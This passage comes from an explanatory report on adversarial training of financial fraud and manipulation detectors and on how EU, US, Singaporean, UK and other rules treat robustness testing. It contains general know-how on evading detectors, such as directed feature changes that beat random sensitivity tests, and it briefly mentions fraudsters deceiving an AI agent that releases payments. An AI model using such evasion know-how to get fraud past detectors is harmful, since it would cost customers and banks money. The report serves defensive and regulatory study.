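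With 1,000 posts, a gap of 203 is far too large to be due to chance. But the new detector could also draw on prices and user data, while the DeepSeek baseline read only the text. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues removed the price data and the original text from their detector, leaving only features that a language model had extracted. Its F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the DeepSeek baseline. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the extra information. The researchers did not report results for the same detector trained without an adapting opponent, which would have isolated the effect of adversarial training.

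### What machine-written posts can show

Researchers know the correct label for each synthetic post and can give the same posts to every detector. The stealth test shows that this detector does not depend only on familiar promotional phrases. A firm could use a similar test to check whether a new version of its detector can still detect manipulation without them.

The test is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on posts by real promoters. DeepSeek-32B generated both the simulated posts used in training and the test posts, so the detector may have learned that model's style. Posts from another language model, or from people paid to write them, would make a better test.

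All 1,000 stealth posts were manipulative, so the test does not measure false alarms. A fair test would add honest posts by people who like a token. On their broader test data, Shi and colleagues report 90% precision and 91% recall. If 8.7% of those cases were manipulative, as in the Twitter threads they collected, the false-positive rate was about 1%. At that rate, precision would drop to about 49% on a platform where only 1% of posts were manipulative.

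The simulated prices also partly reveal the correct label, because the simulator raises the price in proportion to a score for how manipulative the posts are. In the real Twitter data, the researchers used unusual surges in price and trading volume to help decide which threads to label as manipulative. A detector that sees prices can therefore do well on these labels without learning to tell manipulation from excitement about real news.

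Synthetic trading records can have the same weakness. *ReguSim* (2026) is a set of tests for language models in financial compliance. The program that creates its basic spoofing examples randomly chooses which records to label as spoofing and marks those orders as cancelled. *ReguSim* states that these labels do not measure deceptive intent or real market impact. A detector could score well on these examples by learning how the program works.

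### Use by exchanges, regulators and vendors

Regulators are quickly adopting AI for surveillance. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies use it to monitor exposures and communications. The CFTC's chairman said in October 2026 that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

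SEBI, India's securities regulator, offers the most detailed public example. Chakraborty and Bhatia report that it took action against a JPMorgan unit six days after SEBI's systems flagged suspicious trading in a new closing auction. An alert from its AI and machine-learning tools contributed to the case. SEBI later lifted a trading ban after impounding the alleged gains, and its investigation continues. It also compares promotional posts on social media with trading activity, for a purpose similar to that of Hide-and-Shill.

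Exchanges and industry bodies have adopted machine learning faster than trading firms. Nasdaq's surveillance tool combines deep learning, models adapted from earlier ones and feedback from human analysts, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq's Lessons in Machine Learning Yield New Surveillance Tool*. *Finra plans machine learning push against market rigging* describes how the US brokerage industry's self-regulator has trained models to find spoofing. Most trading firms still rely on fixed rules or run small trials, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

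None of these accounts describes adversarial training, and there appears to be no public evidence that any exchange, regulator or surveillance vendor uses it in production. This is only weak evidence that nobody does, because surveillance teams have good reason to keep their methods secret. Manipulators could use a description of the training attacks to learn which tactics the detector was trained to catch.

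Many firms must by law monitor trading, as later sections describe. Those that still use fixed rules could begin with adversarial testing, in which they search for simulated trading patterns that their rules miss, as Nandi and colleagues did, and then revise the rules. They would need to run the test both with and without their order limits, because if a limit blocks every order large enough to trigger an alert, the detector will report no alerts however poor it is.

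## What European Union law requires

No European Union law in force in December 2026 requires a bank, payment firm or exchange to train its detector adversarially. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, includes a duty to deal with adversarial examples and data poisoning, but that duty does not apply until December 2027 and will cover few fraud detectors. The rules that already bind financial firms cover computer security, trading surveillance and payment monitoring, and they let firms choose how to train their detectors.

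### The wording of Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Most of the Act's technical duties apply to this legal category. The provider is responsible for meeting Article 15. A provider is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a bank that builds its own model is a provider.

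The fifth paragraph requires providers to adopt measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. These include data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This description is close to what fraud researchers call evasion.

Article 15 of the AI Act does not prescribe a training method, perturbation budget, test attack or minimum robust performance. A provider might comply by checking inputs, sending unusual cases to a person, retraining quickly or training adversarially. It could also argue that some attacks are not a realistic risk, because the Act requires measures against them only "where appropriate". Article 55 explicitly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. Legislators therefore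 evidently knew how to require such testing, but they did not do so in Article 15.

Article 9 still requires a provider to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance, and the technical documentation must include the robustness metrics and signed test reports. Under Article 8, compliance also depends partly on the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most lenders came to use adversarial training, one that did not might have to explain why. It would be hard to argue today that the state of the art requires adversarial training, because the results for loan models in *TabularBench* varied so widely.

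It is also unclear who counts as an attacker. The paragraph opens by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A hacker who changes training labels clearly fits that description. A loan applicant who overstates their income is using the application form as intended, so a lender could argue that this is ordinary dishonesty, not an attack on the system. But the definition of adversarial examples is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so it is at least as plausible that the applicant counts as an attacker.

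The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, left Article 15 unchanged but added another way to meet its cybersecurity requirements. Under the amended text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system meets those requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products, and satisfies that law's essential security requirements. The system must still meet Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. The change will mainly help vendors, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies place on the market and not models that a bank builds for its own use.

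### Why most fraud detectors are not high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. Only Annex III matters for financial detectors. Its list of purposes is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and detecting payment fraud is not on it.

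Point 5(b) of the annex covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. A card-payment detector hardly needs this exception, because it estimates whether a payment is genuine, not whether the customer can repay a debt. The exception matters for loan applications, where the two tasks overlap. The Commission's typical example is a tool that finds forged identity documents or income statements.

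The draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, would classify common systems as follows.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card-payment fraud detector | No | Annex III does not list this purpose |
| Tool that finds forged documents in loan applications | No | The fraud exception applies |
| Credit-scoring model for consumer loans | Yes | Point 5(b) |
| Credit-scoring model that also flags some fraud | Yes | Fraud detection is not its main purpose |
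| Money-laundering detector | Ordinarily no | It does not assess creditworthiness |
| Life or health insurance pricing model with a fraud feature | Yes | Point 5(c) has no fraud exception |
| Detector of false health insurance claims | No | Handling claims is neither risk assessment nor pricing |

The Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud, so the exception for fraud detection does not cover money-laundering detectors. They are still outside the high-risk category unless a bank also intends them for credit assessment and links them to it. In insurance, a fraud feature is outside the category only if it is a separate system. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, therefore advises firms to document carefully what each system is for.

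The insurance rule, point 5(c), covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so it does not apply to car or home insurance. Most insurance fraud detectors examine claims, and the Commission treats examining claims as a separate activity from risk assessment and pricing.

Fraud detectors are harder to classify when their scores feed into credit decisions. The draft allows a fraud detector to remain outside point 5(b) even if the lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. But another passage treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Suppose a lender's fraud model gives an application a score of 0.6, too low to reject it outright, and the credit model then uses that score to lower the applicant's rating. The fraud model would fall outside point 5(b) under the first passage but might fall within it under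 the second. The final guidelines would be more useful if they settled this case.

A lender can't avoid the category by having an employee approve each decision, because the Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to whether a purpose is on the list. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as credit scoring normally does.

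Article 15 will therefore cover consumer versions of the loan models on which researchers have tested adversarial training most thoroughly. It will not cover most payment detectors, although these face attackers who adapt from week to week. Point 5(b) is meant to protect people from unfair exclusion from essential services, so the classification does not depend on how often criminals attack a system.

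The Act can still affect the vendor of an exempt detector. If a lender builds that detector into a high-risk credit system, the lender and the vendor must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor will provide. The lender could use this agreement to obtain the vendor's robustness results or permission to run its own attacks.

### The guidelines are still a draft

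As of early December 2026, the European Commission appears not to have published the final guidelines. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

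The guidelines will not bind courts, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point. They cover only classification. The Commission must issue separate guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and those could explain what "where appropriate" means for adversarial examples.

### Trade surveillance under Annex III

Annex III has no entry for trade surveillance, though its entries on law enforcement and employment could cover particular systems.

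The law-enforcement entry includes systems that profile people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes. It applies when an authority uses the system or someone else uses it on the authority's behalf, and the European Commission interprets this to include private companies that carry out outsourced work. An exchange or broker that monitors trading to meet its own legal duty is not normally doing an authority's work, so its detector should fall outside the entry. But if a financial regulator with powers to investigate crimes used a model to profile suspected manipulators in a criminal case, that model could well be high-risk.

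The employment entry covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Whether it covers a detector that a bank uses on its own traders depends on what the bank intends the detector to do. A detector that only flags suspicious orders for compliance staff probably falls outside the entry. The bank would find it harder to argue this if it also used the alerts in appraisals or dismissal decisions.

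### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

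Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the Commission's draft, the existing definition of a material change in bank capital rules will help determine what counts as a significant change for credit scoring. Routine retraining on recent data may not count, but switching to a new training procedure might. A lender that added adversarial training to an old credit model in 2028 could therefore bring the whole system under the Act. This gives lenders a reason to make the change before December 2027 or to put it off.

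Financial supervisors, such as BaFin in Germany and the central bank in Ireland, will generally enforce these rules for the systems that financial firms use in their regulated business. They keep this role even when a bank builds its system on its own general-purpose model, a case that the Commission's AI Office would otherwise supervise.

### DORA tests the system around the model

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment firms, investment firms and trading venues since January 2025. All but the smallest must run a testing programme and, at least once a year, test the systems that support critical or important functions. The tests can include vulnerability scans, source code reviews, performance tests and simulated break-ins. Supervisors also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems.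 These tests normally take place every three years.

A fraud detector will often be among the systems a firm has to test. DORA covers whether the detector keeps running, whether outsiders can gain access to it and whether its data remain intact. It does not require the firm to measure recall under attack, so a detector could pass on all three and still approve most altered frauds.

DORA offers limited protection against poisoning. A bank's DORA controls should prevent or detect a criminal breaking into its database and changing fraud labels. But in the attack that Paladini and colleagues simulated, the poisoned records are ordinary transfers. The database works as designed, so a security test would probably find nothing wrong.

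Firms could still use DORA tests to study robustness. A threat-led test might include an attempt to get a fraudulent transfer past the detector. One success would reveal a weakness, but a validation team needs the repeated attacks described earlier to reliably estimate how many altered payments the detector misses. When a vendor supplies a detector that supports a critical function, DORA also requires the contract to include rights of access, inspection and audit, which may help the bank arrange such a test.

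### Market-abuse rules require effective surveillance

The Market Abuse Regulation comes closer to regulating how well a detector performs. Trading venues must have effective systems to prevent and detect insider dealing and market manipulation, and firms that arrange or execute trades professionally must be able to detect and report suspicious orders. The rules cover attempted as well as completed manipulation, so they apply to a spoofing order even if it never moves the price.

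Delegated Regulation 2016/957 requires surveillance to cover every trade and every order that a trader places, changes or cancels, and to generate alerts for people to analyse. Firms must audit and review their arrangements at least once a year and update them when necessary. The rules are proportionate to the size and nature of the business and do not require machine learning.

Firms that trade by algorithm have a more specific duty under Delegated Regulation 2017/589. Each year they must review whether their surveillance system and its settings are still adequate, including how well the system limits false positives and false negatives. A false negative is a missed case of manipulation, and a firm can hardly estimate how many it misses by looking only at the cases it caught.

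Adversarial testing with simulated manipulation would help fill that gap, but the law does not require it, and a firm could carry out its review by sampling old alerts instead. However, "effective" is a demanding standard, and a firm whose detection rules missed small variations on a known pattern would struggle to defend them in an enforcement case.

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation imposes similar duties in crypto markets. It also prohibits promoters from shilling a token without properly disclosing their interest in it, so it covers much of what Hide-and-Shill is designed to detect.

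### Payments law sets limits on fraud

The payment rules in force in December 2026 still come from the second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2018/389. Payment firms must monitor transactions for unauthorised or fraudulent payments and consider at least stolen credentials, the amount, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware and unusual use of the customer's device or software. The requirement to consider known fraud scenarios fits ordinary training better than adversarial training.

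The same regulation gives firms a stronger incentive by letting them skip two-factor authentication for remote payments that their monitoring identifies as low-risk, but only if their fraud rate stays below a limit. The rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type.

| Largest payment the firm can exempt | Fraud limit, cards | Fraud limit, credit transfers |
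|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a firm handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €500,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt low-risk payments of up to €250 from customer authentication. If fraudsters adapt and losses double, the rate rises to 0.10%. After two consecutive quarters above the 0.06% limit, the firm can exempt payments only up to €100, and more customers will have to authenticate themselves. A detector that fails against adaptive attackers therefore makes paying less convenient and loses the firm sales, in addition to the stolen money.

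Firms that use this exemption must also have their methodology, model and reported fraud rates audited at least once a year. Among the payment rules that already apply, this audit is the closest to a check on the model's robustness, because the fraud rates reflect the actions of real fraudsters. The check is still incomplete, since the fraud rate depends on every control the firm uses and rises only after losses have occurred. A firm can also lower the rate by requiring authentication more often, without improving the detector.

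Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on replacement rules, the Payment Services Regulation, in November 2025. The Commission's original proposal gave firms 18 months to prepare after the regulation entered into force. The regulation would strengthen transaction monitoring and let payment firms share information about fraud. Under the agreement, firms that lack adequate fraud prevention would also have to cover some of their customers' losses. This liability would make a weak detector more expensive for firms, but it would not require them to train detectors in any particular way.

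### Technical standards and their legal effect

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, and a provider can prove compliance in another way. A harmonised standard that recommended adversarial training would therefore not make it legally compulsory, although many firms would probably follow the standard to avoid having to justify an alternative.

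The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month. The rest were still in development, including the two that matter most for Article 15, which cover accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). A company that follows the quality-management standard gains no presumption that its model can withstand adversarial examples.

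Some international standards already address robustness. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a given range. A bank could apply them to a neural-network detector if it defined the range using realistic validity rules and costs. Both were written for neural networks, so they are less useful for the boosted trees that many banks prefer. ISO/IEC 42001, which companies often cite as evidence of responsible AI, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI but doesn't set a level of robustness for any model.

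None of these ISO documents creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. That would require European standards bodies to adopt the content and the EU to publish the reference. ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, has published a European Standard on AI security, EN 304 223, but it creates no presumption either because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. Although the law does not make any of these documents binding on a vendor, a bank can do so by writing them into the vendor's contract.

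## What supervisors in the United States, Singapore and elsewhere ask

Outside the European Union, supervisors have mostly issued guidance on AI in finance. None of the texts described here requires a firm to train a detector adversarially, but several give banks reason to test one adversarially. Singapore's central bank found in 2024 that some banks already ran such tests on their AI models.

### The US guidance on model risk

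On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped model validation since 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The new text, SR 26-2, is attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

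The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A fraud detector built from boosted trees fits that definition, but investigators' fixed blocking rules generally do not. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It would therefore not cover a bank's copy of the language-model agent in the Coinbase study. If a bank copied Amazon's ProFraudGuard, the generator would be excluded, and the detector would be hard to classify because it is a small language model that only produces a score. The agencies leave the choice of controls for excluded tools to the bank's own risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon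 ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not fault a bank under SR 26-2 merely for skipping an adversarial test, but could intervene if a neglected detector endangered the bank itself.

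The new text never mentions adversarial testing, evasion or poisoning. The agencies' examples of testing during model development are out-of-sample testing, out-of-time testing and comparisons with alternative methods. For validation, they add back-testing, outlier analysis and benchmarking against other models. The 2011 guidance came somewhat closer to adversarial testing, because it told banks to check how small changes in inputs affected a model's output and to try extreme values. The new text drops both passages.

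### What the named tests can find

The tests differ in how much they reveal about fraudsters who adapt.

| Test | What the bank does | What it shows about adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample | Scores records held back from training | Very little, if they come from the same period |
| Out-of-time | Scores records from a later period | How the new detector handles tricks developed against the old one |
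| Back-testing | Compares past scores with outcomes | Losses to adaptation, once labels arrive |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changes inputs and watches the score | Which features sway the score, though not the attacker's best combination |
| Adversarial testing | Searches for permitted changes that fool the detector | Weak points before deployment, within the threat model |

Out-of-time testing is the most useful of the tests that SR 26-2 names, because real criminals produced the later records it uses. But those criminals were responding to an older detector, as in the GAMER study, so the result shows only how the new detector would perform in the first days after launch, before anyone has probed it.

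Sensitivity analysis resembles adversarial testing, but random changes to a detector's inputs can miss evasions that a fraudster would find. In the earlier logistic example, the fraudster evaded the detector by lowering one feature by 0.5. If a tester moves that feature at random by up to 0.5 in either direction, the fraud gets through in about 17% of trials, whereas a fraudster who knows which way to move it gets through every time. The gap widens when evasion requires changing more features. If five features must each move in a particular direction, random changes get all five directions right only about 3% of the time.

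### How a bank might apply SR 26-2 to a detector

Under SR 26-2, the rigour of testing should match a model's complexity and materiality, and materiality depends on the model's purpose and on how much business it affects. A detector that scores every card payment affects a great deal of business. The agencies also treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier, and these would include most money-laundering detectors. A validation team could use either point to justify an adversarial test to its managers, although the agencies have not told it to run one.

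The agencies regard a model as inherently riskier when it rests on more assumptions or more critical ones. Adversarial training adds assumptions, because someone has to choose a mutability mask, a perturbation budget and perhaps a set of falsification costs. A validator would have to examine those choices when assessing the model's conceptual soundness, so the bank takes on more validation work for a detector that may be harder to fool.

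To check such choices, the agencies recommend comparing the results with real outcomes when a design relies heavily on expert judgement. Feedzai's cost table, for example, assigns the highest cost to switching to a completely different card. A bank using that table could look at confirmed frauds from the following months and count how often criminals had switched cards. If they did so constantly, the assumed cost was probably too high.

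Under SR 26-2, validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies also accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model sooner, provided it gives more attention to the model's limits and perhaps restricts its use or monitors it more closely. In the earlier retraining example, a bank that deployed first and validated afterwards could cut the minimum delay from 19 days to 14. The risk is that a hastily retrained detector might block many honest customers.

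Vendors often withhold their code and data, but the agencies still expect a bank to understand the design and performance of a model it buys and to keep checking that the model remains reliable. A bank can test such a model with black-box attacks, which need only the scores that the vendor's detector returns. The bank would want the vendor's permission, and a test copy to keep thousands of artificial payments out of the live system.

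### The Treasury-backed framework

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a set of 230 control objectives. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 100 financial institutions helped to develop it, along with an industry council and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations. *Govern, Map, Measure, and Manage*, by the consultancy TCS, describes the framework as voluntary and led by industry.

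A bank first fills out a questionnaire that places it at a stage of AI adoption. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the controls are sorted by stage, so a bank just starting with AI doesn't need the same controls as one that depends on it. A matrix links each objective to the risk it addresses. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF*, a separate guide gives examples of suitable controls and of evidence that they work.

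The objectives cover areas including data, model development, validation, monitoring and suppliers. Evasion would mostly fall under validation, and poisoning under data and monitoring. Because the guide's controls and evidence are only examples, a bank could offer adversarial test results or something else as evidence for a validation objective. Even an objective that named adversarial training would not require anyone to use it.

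The framework uses the four functions of NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage) and adds controls for finance under each (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). NIST's framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among common security concerns, and its "measure" function includes evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. A bank that follows NIST's framework carefully therefore has to consider both threats, but it can choose how to test for them.

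The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry group through which firms share warnings about threats, had already published papers on adversarial threats to AI, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

Although the framework is voluntary, Lowenstein Sandler argues that state regulators look to documents like it to learn what good practice is, even when federal oversight is lighter. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has reason to stress this. But a bank with no record of considering evasion would be in a weaker position with any supervisor who had read the framework.

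### NIST's view of adversarial training

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the only US government document discussed here that assesses adversarial training directly. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up relatively well.

In randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. This can guarantee that no change within a certain distance would alter the result, but the guarantee has the same weakness as a distance budget. Formal verification uses the kind of proof described earlier for tree models and becomes very slow for large networks.

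Vassilev and colleagues conclude that all three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy and require extra computation. They regard designing models that resist evasion and remain accurate as an open problem, and accept that organisations may have to decide which qualities matter most for a given use. As defences against poisoning, they describe cleaning the training data and using training methods that tolerate some corrupted records. Cleaning by filtering outliers did not consistently help in the bank-transfer experiments by Paladini and colleagues.

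The taxonomy is a voluntary technical reference, and NIST does not supervise banks. A bank could reasonably cite it to support either adversarial training or a decision to keep performance on clean data high and invest in faster retraining.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Firms should have their oversight and risk-assessment arrangements in place by 7 October 2027 and meet the expectations on controls by 7 October 2028. Those controls include evaluation, testing and cybersecurity, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*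 (2026). Neither article mentions adversarial testing.

When MAS assesses a firm's risk, it can consider how well the firm follows MAS guidelines. This gives the guidelines more force than SR 26-2, although they are not law and breaching them is not an offence.

The MAS's final guidelines have no exemption for fraud detectors like the one in the EU's AI Act. Basic policies are enough only where poor performance by the AI is unlikely to materially harm the firm, its customers or other stakeholders, such as when it proofreads emails, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). A detector that approves or blocks payments could hardly qualify. The MAS expects the strictest controls for credit decisions, insurance underwriting and other activities with a high impact on customers, and a bank would have to judge whether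 its fraud detection is one of them.

ASIFMA (2026), a trade body that represents about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia, had tried to narrow this scope. It complained that the draft could impose full AI governance on low-impact internal tools, and gave anomaly detection as its example. Anomaly detection in payments is not low-impact, because a missed case can empty a customer's account, though the description may be fair for software that spots odd entries in an expense ledger.

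The MAS's November 2025 draft also excluded tools that only follow predefined rules, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. If the final text keeps that exclusion, a broker that monitors trading with fixed thresholds would face fewer expectations than one that uses a learned detector, even if manipulators found the thresholds easier to avoid.

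### What the MAS means by testing

The clearest evidence of the MAS's views on adversarial testing is its December 2024 information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, which describes what it found at banks. The paper lists tests that banks may use to check that a model is robust and stable, including sensitivity analysis, comparisons of older and newer data, and a search for patterns in the model's errors. Banks also stress-tested models on unusual inputs, and some tested them under unexpected conditions, for example through adversarial testing or red teaming, in which staff play the attacker. The MAS considers such tests especially important for models in high-risk or customer-facing uses.

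This describes what banks do, without instructing them to do it. It also covers AI models of every kind, so the banks that ran adversarial tests may have run them on chatbots rather than fraud detectors.

The same paper uses fraud detection to explain how a bank should choose its performance measures. A bank that wants to catch as much fraud as possible should concentrate on missed frauds, even if that means more false alarms. Most banks set thresholds for acceptable performance, and the MAS writes that developers and validators need to agree on them. A bank could add a threshold for performance under attack, for example requiring recall of at least 60% against a specified attack budget. Developers would then know before training how robust the detector had to be, and validators could not quietly lower the standard after seeing the results.

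The draft guidelines were less clear on this point. ASIFMA asked what the MAS meant by "stress testing", which could mean checking whether a system copes with heavy use or how the AI behaves when someone puts it under pressure. A fraud detector that scores ten times the usual number of payments without slowing down would pass the first kind of test, but may still approve most disguised frauds. Even a test of the AI's behaviour can miss evasion if it concentrates on extreme inputs, because disguised frauds usually lie well inside the normal range.

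*MAS Unveils Draft AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, a summary of the draft by the AI auditing company BABL AI, lists vulnerability to adversarial attacks among the risks of generative AI. But researchers have studied evasion of ordinary detectors since at least 2004. A bank that looked for adversarial risk only in its generative AI would overlook its detectors, which criminals have the strongest financial reason to attack.

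The MAS also holds firms responsible for AI that they buy. If a supplier offers too little assurance, the firm should add compensating controls, and if the risk remains too high, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The draft was more detailed and mentioned "compensatory testing" to fill gaps in what suppliers disclose. ASIFMA asked how a bank should decide that a disclosure is inadequate. For a fraud detector, one workable answer is to treat a disclosure as inadequate if it covers only performance on clean data. The bank can then use a black-box attack to test the detector's robustness itself.

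The MAS gave firms more time than it first proposed. The draft offered a single 12-month transition period, and ASIFMA asked for a phased timetable. In March 2026, between the draft and the final text, the MAS published a handbook with case studies, which a consortium of 24 financial and other firms had helped to write, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

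### The Financial Stability Board

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. The FSB coordinates financial regulators from the major economies. It cannot bind firms, so its recommendations take effect only if national authorities act on them or firms choose to follow them.

Four of the FSB's practices concern governance, and the other eight cover an AI system from selection to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). On performance, the FSB recommends testing and continuous monitoring in proportion to a system's importance and risk, as InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports. This closely resembles the MAS approach, perhaps partly because Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the MAS, led the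 FSB's work on AI. A letter from the trade body GFMA (2026) is addressed to Ho, among others, in that role.

The June draft separated performance management from AI-related cyber risk, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). This division is sensible for most purposes, but it can lead both teams to miss evasion. A bank's security staff may see nothing wrong with a payment that arrives through the normal channel with valid credentials, while the team that monitors the detector's performance may treat a drop in recall as ordinary drift. The bank would need to make one of them responsible for checking whether someone caused the drop deliberately.

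The main changes between the draft and the final version concern AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now recommends that firms define in advance when an agent must seek human approval. The recommendation could affect a bank that lets an agent investigate alerts and release blocked payments, because a fraudster might try to deceive the agent as well as the detector. It has little effect on a conventional model that only produces scores.

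### Britain, Hong Kong and India

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026 but proposed no new rules. It found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, according to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also said that good firms test outcomes for different kinds of consumer.

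That second point matters for adversarial training, which shifts a detector towards features that are hard to fake, such as a long account history. Recent immigrants and young people often lack one for innocent reasons. A firm that trained its detector adversarially would need to check whether the additional false alarms fell mainly on them, which it could not tell from the overall false-positive rate.

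The Prudential Regulation Authority sets separate expectations for the largest British banks. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The statement covers models across the bank, so its principles on development and independent validation can apply to a fraud detector.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority published high-level principles on AI in 2019. In September 2024 it asked banks to study whether AI could improve their monitoring for money laundering. ASIFMA praises Hong Kong for judging AI by its overall risk instead of by fixed categories.

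In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India recommended that financial firms carry out red teaming throughout an AI system's life, and more often for riskier systems. Of the proposals described here, this comes closest to a general expectation of adversarial testing, but it does not bind firms. "Red teaming" is also broad enough that a few inventive attempts to fool a model could qualify, and these would not measure the model's recall under attack.

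### US securities and derivatives markets

US market rules create binding duties to detect manipulation. Regulation 38.156 of the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, requires futures exchanges to maintain an automated surveillance system that can detect potential trading violations. The system must process each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the end of the trading day. It must also be able to flag unusual patterns, compare trading statistics and reconstruct the sequence of events. The Securities Exchange Act requires securities exchanges to enforce their members' compliance with the law.

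The CFTC's rule describes what a surveillance system must be able to do and leaves the method open. An exchange can use fixed rules or a learned detector, and it has no duty to measure how well either detects a manipulator who changes tactics. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing obligations still apply when they use AI, including for surveillance, but did not add a robustness test.

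### The instruments compared

"Not confirmed" in the table means that the accounts cited above describe testing too generally to settle the point. The EU entries summarise the previous section.

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers detectors? | Asks for adversarial testing? | Names adversarial training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, SR 26-2 | No | Yes, except generative and agentic AI | No | No |
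| US Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | No | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
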